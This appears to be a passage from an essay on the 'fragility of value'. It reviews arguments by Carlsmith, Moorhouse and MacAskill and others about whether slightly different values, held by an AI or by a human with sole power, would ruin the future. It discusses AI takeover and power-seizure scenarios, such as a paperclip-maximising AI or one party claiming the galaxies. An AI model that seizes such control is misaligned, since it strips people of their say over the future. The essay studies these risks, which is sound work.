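Suppose dystopia counts as −1. If value has no ceiling and a common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001, the safe option is worth about 0.05 and the ambitious one 0.6. If the utopia is worth 0.8, the safe option is worth 0.77 and the ambitious one is still worth 0.6. Someone unsure which view is right has to weigh the two, and Moorhouse and MacAskill find that plausible ways of doing so lead to different choices.

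A more practical objection is that aiming for the ideal may lead to worse decisions than improving on the present. A society that keeps correcting its worst problems might reach a very good future, even if it never comes near the best feasible one. If it instead risks everything on the ideal, it may get neither future, for example because it gives all power to someone who seems to have the right values but doesn't.

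This is a strong objection to gambling on the ideal, but a weaker one to keeping it in mind. Preventing any small group from seizing power, or from claiming the galaxies before anyone has thought about how to use them, would help with both aims. Moorhouse and MacAskill also warn that a society too worried about moral error can become overbearing and stifle the freedom and openness that progress requires.

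### Is one person's ideal future worthless to another?

People disagree about what the best future contains, so it is hard to avoid asking whose values an AI should serve. Some people who worry about AI find this question exasperating because they think everyone is about to die. Carlsmith has some sympathy with them, and agrees that people should put such quarrels aside if they really face a common enemy. But he also thinks we should hold the simple arguments for AI risk to the same standard when we apply them to humans.

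In *An even deeper atheism*, Joe Carlsmith takes the claim that intense optimisation for slightly wrong values ruins the future, and asks why it should apply only to AIs. Yudkowsky argues that reality corrects an AI's false beliefs but not its goals. Soares expects the first advanced AIs to have many conflicting drives, and their final goals to depend on how they resolve those conflicts. But humans also seem to have many conflicting drives, and different people resolve them differently.

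Carlsmith cites the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral theories to train lines that share a stretch of track and then end in towns far apart. Under nearly all of them, people in everyday life should give to charity and not steal from the poor. Taken to extremes, one theory might lead to a universe full of drugged rats, and another to a universe full of people singing hymns inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone. Two kinds of utilitarian can agree on almost everything and still want very different futures, because one wants as much bliss as possible and the other cares only about preventing suffering, so would be content with an empty universe. Even those who want bliss might disagree about which pleasure is best.

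If every such difference is ruinous, then any other person with great power would be as dangerous to you as a paperclip-making AI. You couldn't even trust yourself after reading a book that slightly changed your mind, so the only safe ruler of the universe would be you as you are now. The "deeper atheism" of the title is this refusal to trust anyone else's values with great power. Carlsmith doesn't accept it. He thinks many humans would create a future far better than paperclips, and wouldn't kill everyone.

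### Would people converge?

One objection to the conclusion is that people would reach similar values after enough reflection. Carlsmith calls this hypothesis "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended". Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* gives another reason to doubt it, challenging the common assumption that humans would converge with one another but not with AIs or aliens. It argues that if the target is very narrow, the preferences humans happen to share aren't specific enough to bring everyone to the same point. That would take something about the world itself, such as much stronger arguments for one moral view, which might influence AIs and aliens too. So either hardly anyone converges, or a fairly large share of humans, AIs and aliens might.

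If nobody converges, a selfish response may look tempting, since the only way to get a future you value would be to gain power yourself. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply with some rough numbers. Suppose you hold a billionth of all power, the future is on course for a hundred-millionth of the value it would have if you held all of it, and you manage to increase your power a hundredfold. You have then improved the future by about one part in a million. If there is broad convergence and the future is worth 10% of the best given survival, you could gain as much by raising the chance of survival by one part in 100,000, without seeking power at all. They think a dedicated person could do more than that. (This compares what someone could achieve in each case, so it isn't evidence that convergence will happen.)

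### Does this discredit fragility?

*I still endorse my Reducing Goodhart sequence* reproduces a thread in which readers of Carlsmith's essay discussed this. One argued that powerful agents with different values don't always make us worse off. If they did, population growth would be bad for us, since every new person has slightly different values, yet few people would be better off on an Earth with a tenth of its population. Another replied that this confuses everyday life with the extreme case Carlsmith was asking about, in which one person becomes dictator of the universe and rearranges all of it. In everyday life, neighbours with different values can trade and follow the same laws, and most of them care about each other to some extent.

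The reply seems right, but it shows how much of the danger comes from sole control. Another reader imagined a world where everyone wants tasty food and doesn't care whether others starve. Each person would make a terrible dictator for the rest, but they could all agree to build an AI that feeds everyone. People don't need the future to be run according to their own values, as long as it includes them.

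The best explanation for trusting another human's ideal future is probably that many people want others to get what they want. You may hate your neighbour's taste in music and still expect to do tolerably well under her rule, because she partly wants you to have what you want. One reader argued that this link keeps people's values from diverging even at the extremes. But this concern for others might not survive absolute power. Another reader distrusted even himself with such power, and thought people could reflect well only among equals.

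Carlsmith's comparison therefore counts against the most general version of fragility. Anyone who thinks a stranger's ideal universe would be reasonably good already accepts that some differences in values aren't ruinous, and has to explain why an AI's differences would be. One possible explanation is that the AI would lack this concern for what others want, or have a distorted version of it. This is a more specific claim than that its values would be slightly wrong, and researchers could look for evidence of it.

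Humans face part of the same problem among themselves. People have never had identical values, and they live together partly because nobody has enough power to impose an ideal on everyone else. Carlsmith suggests treating alignment less as a problem of perfecting an AI's values and more as one of balancing power. He doesn't find this very comforting, since AI may upset the existing balance. People who want a good future would need some of the power, but not all of it, and they wouldn't first have to agree on which future is best.
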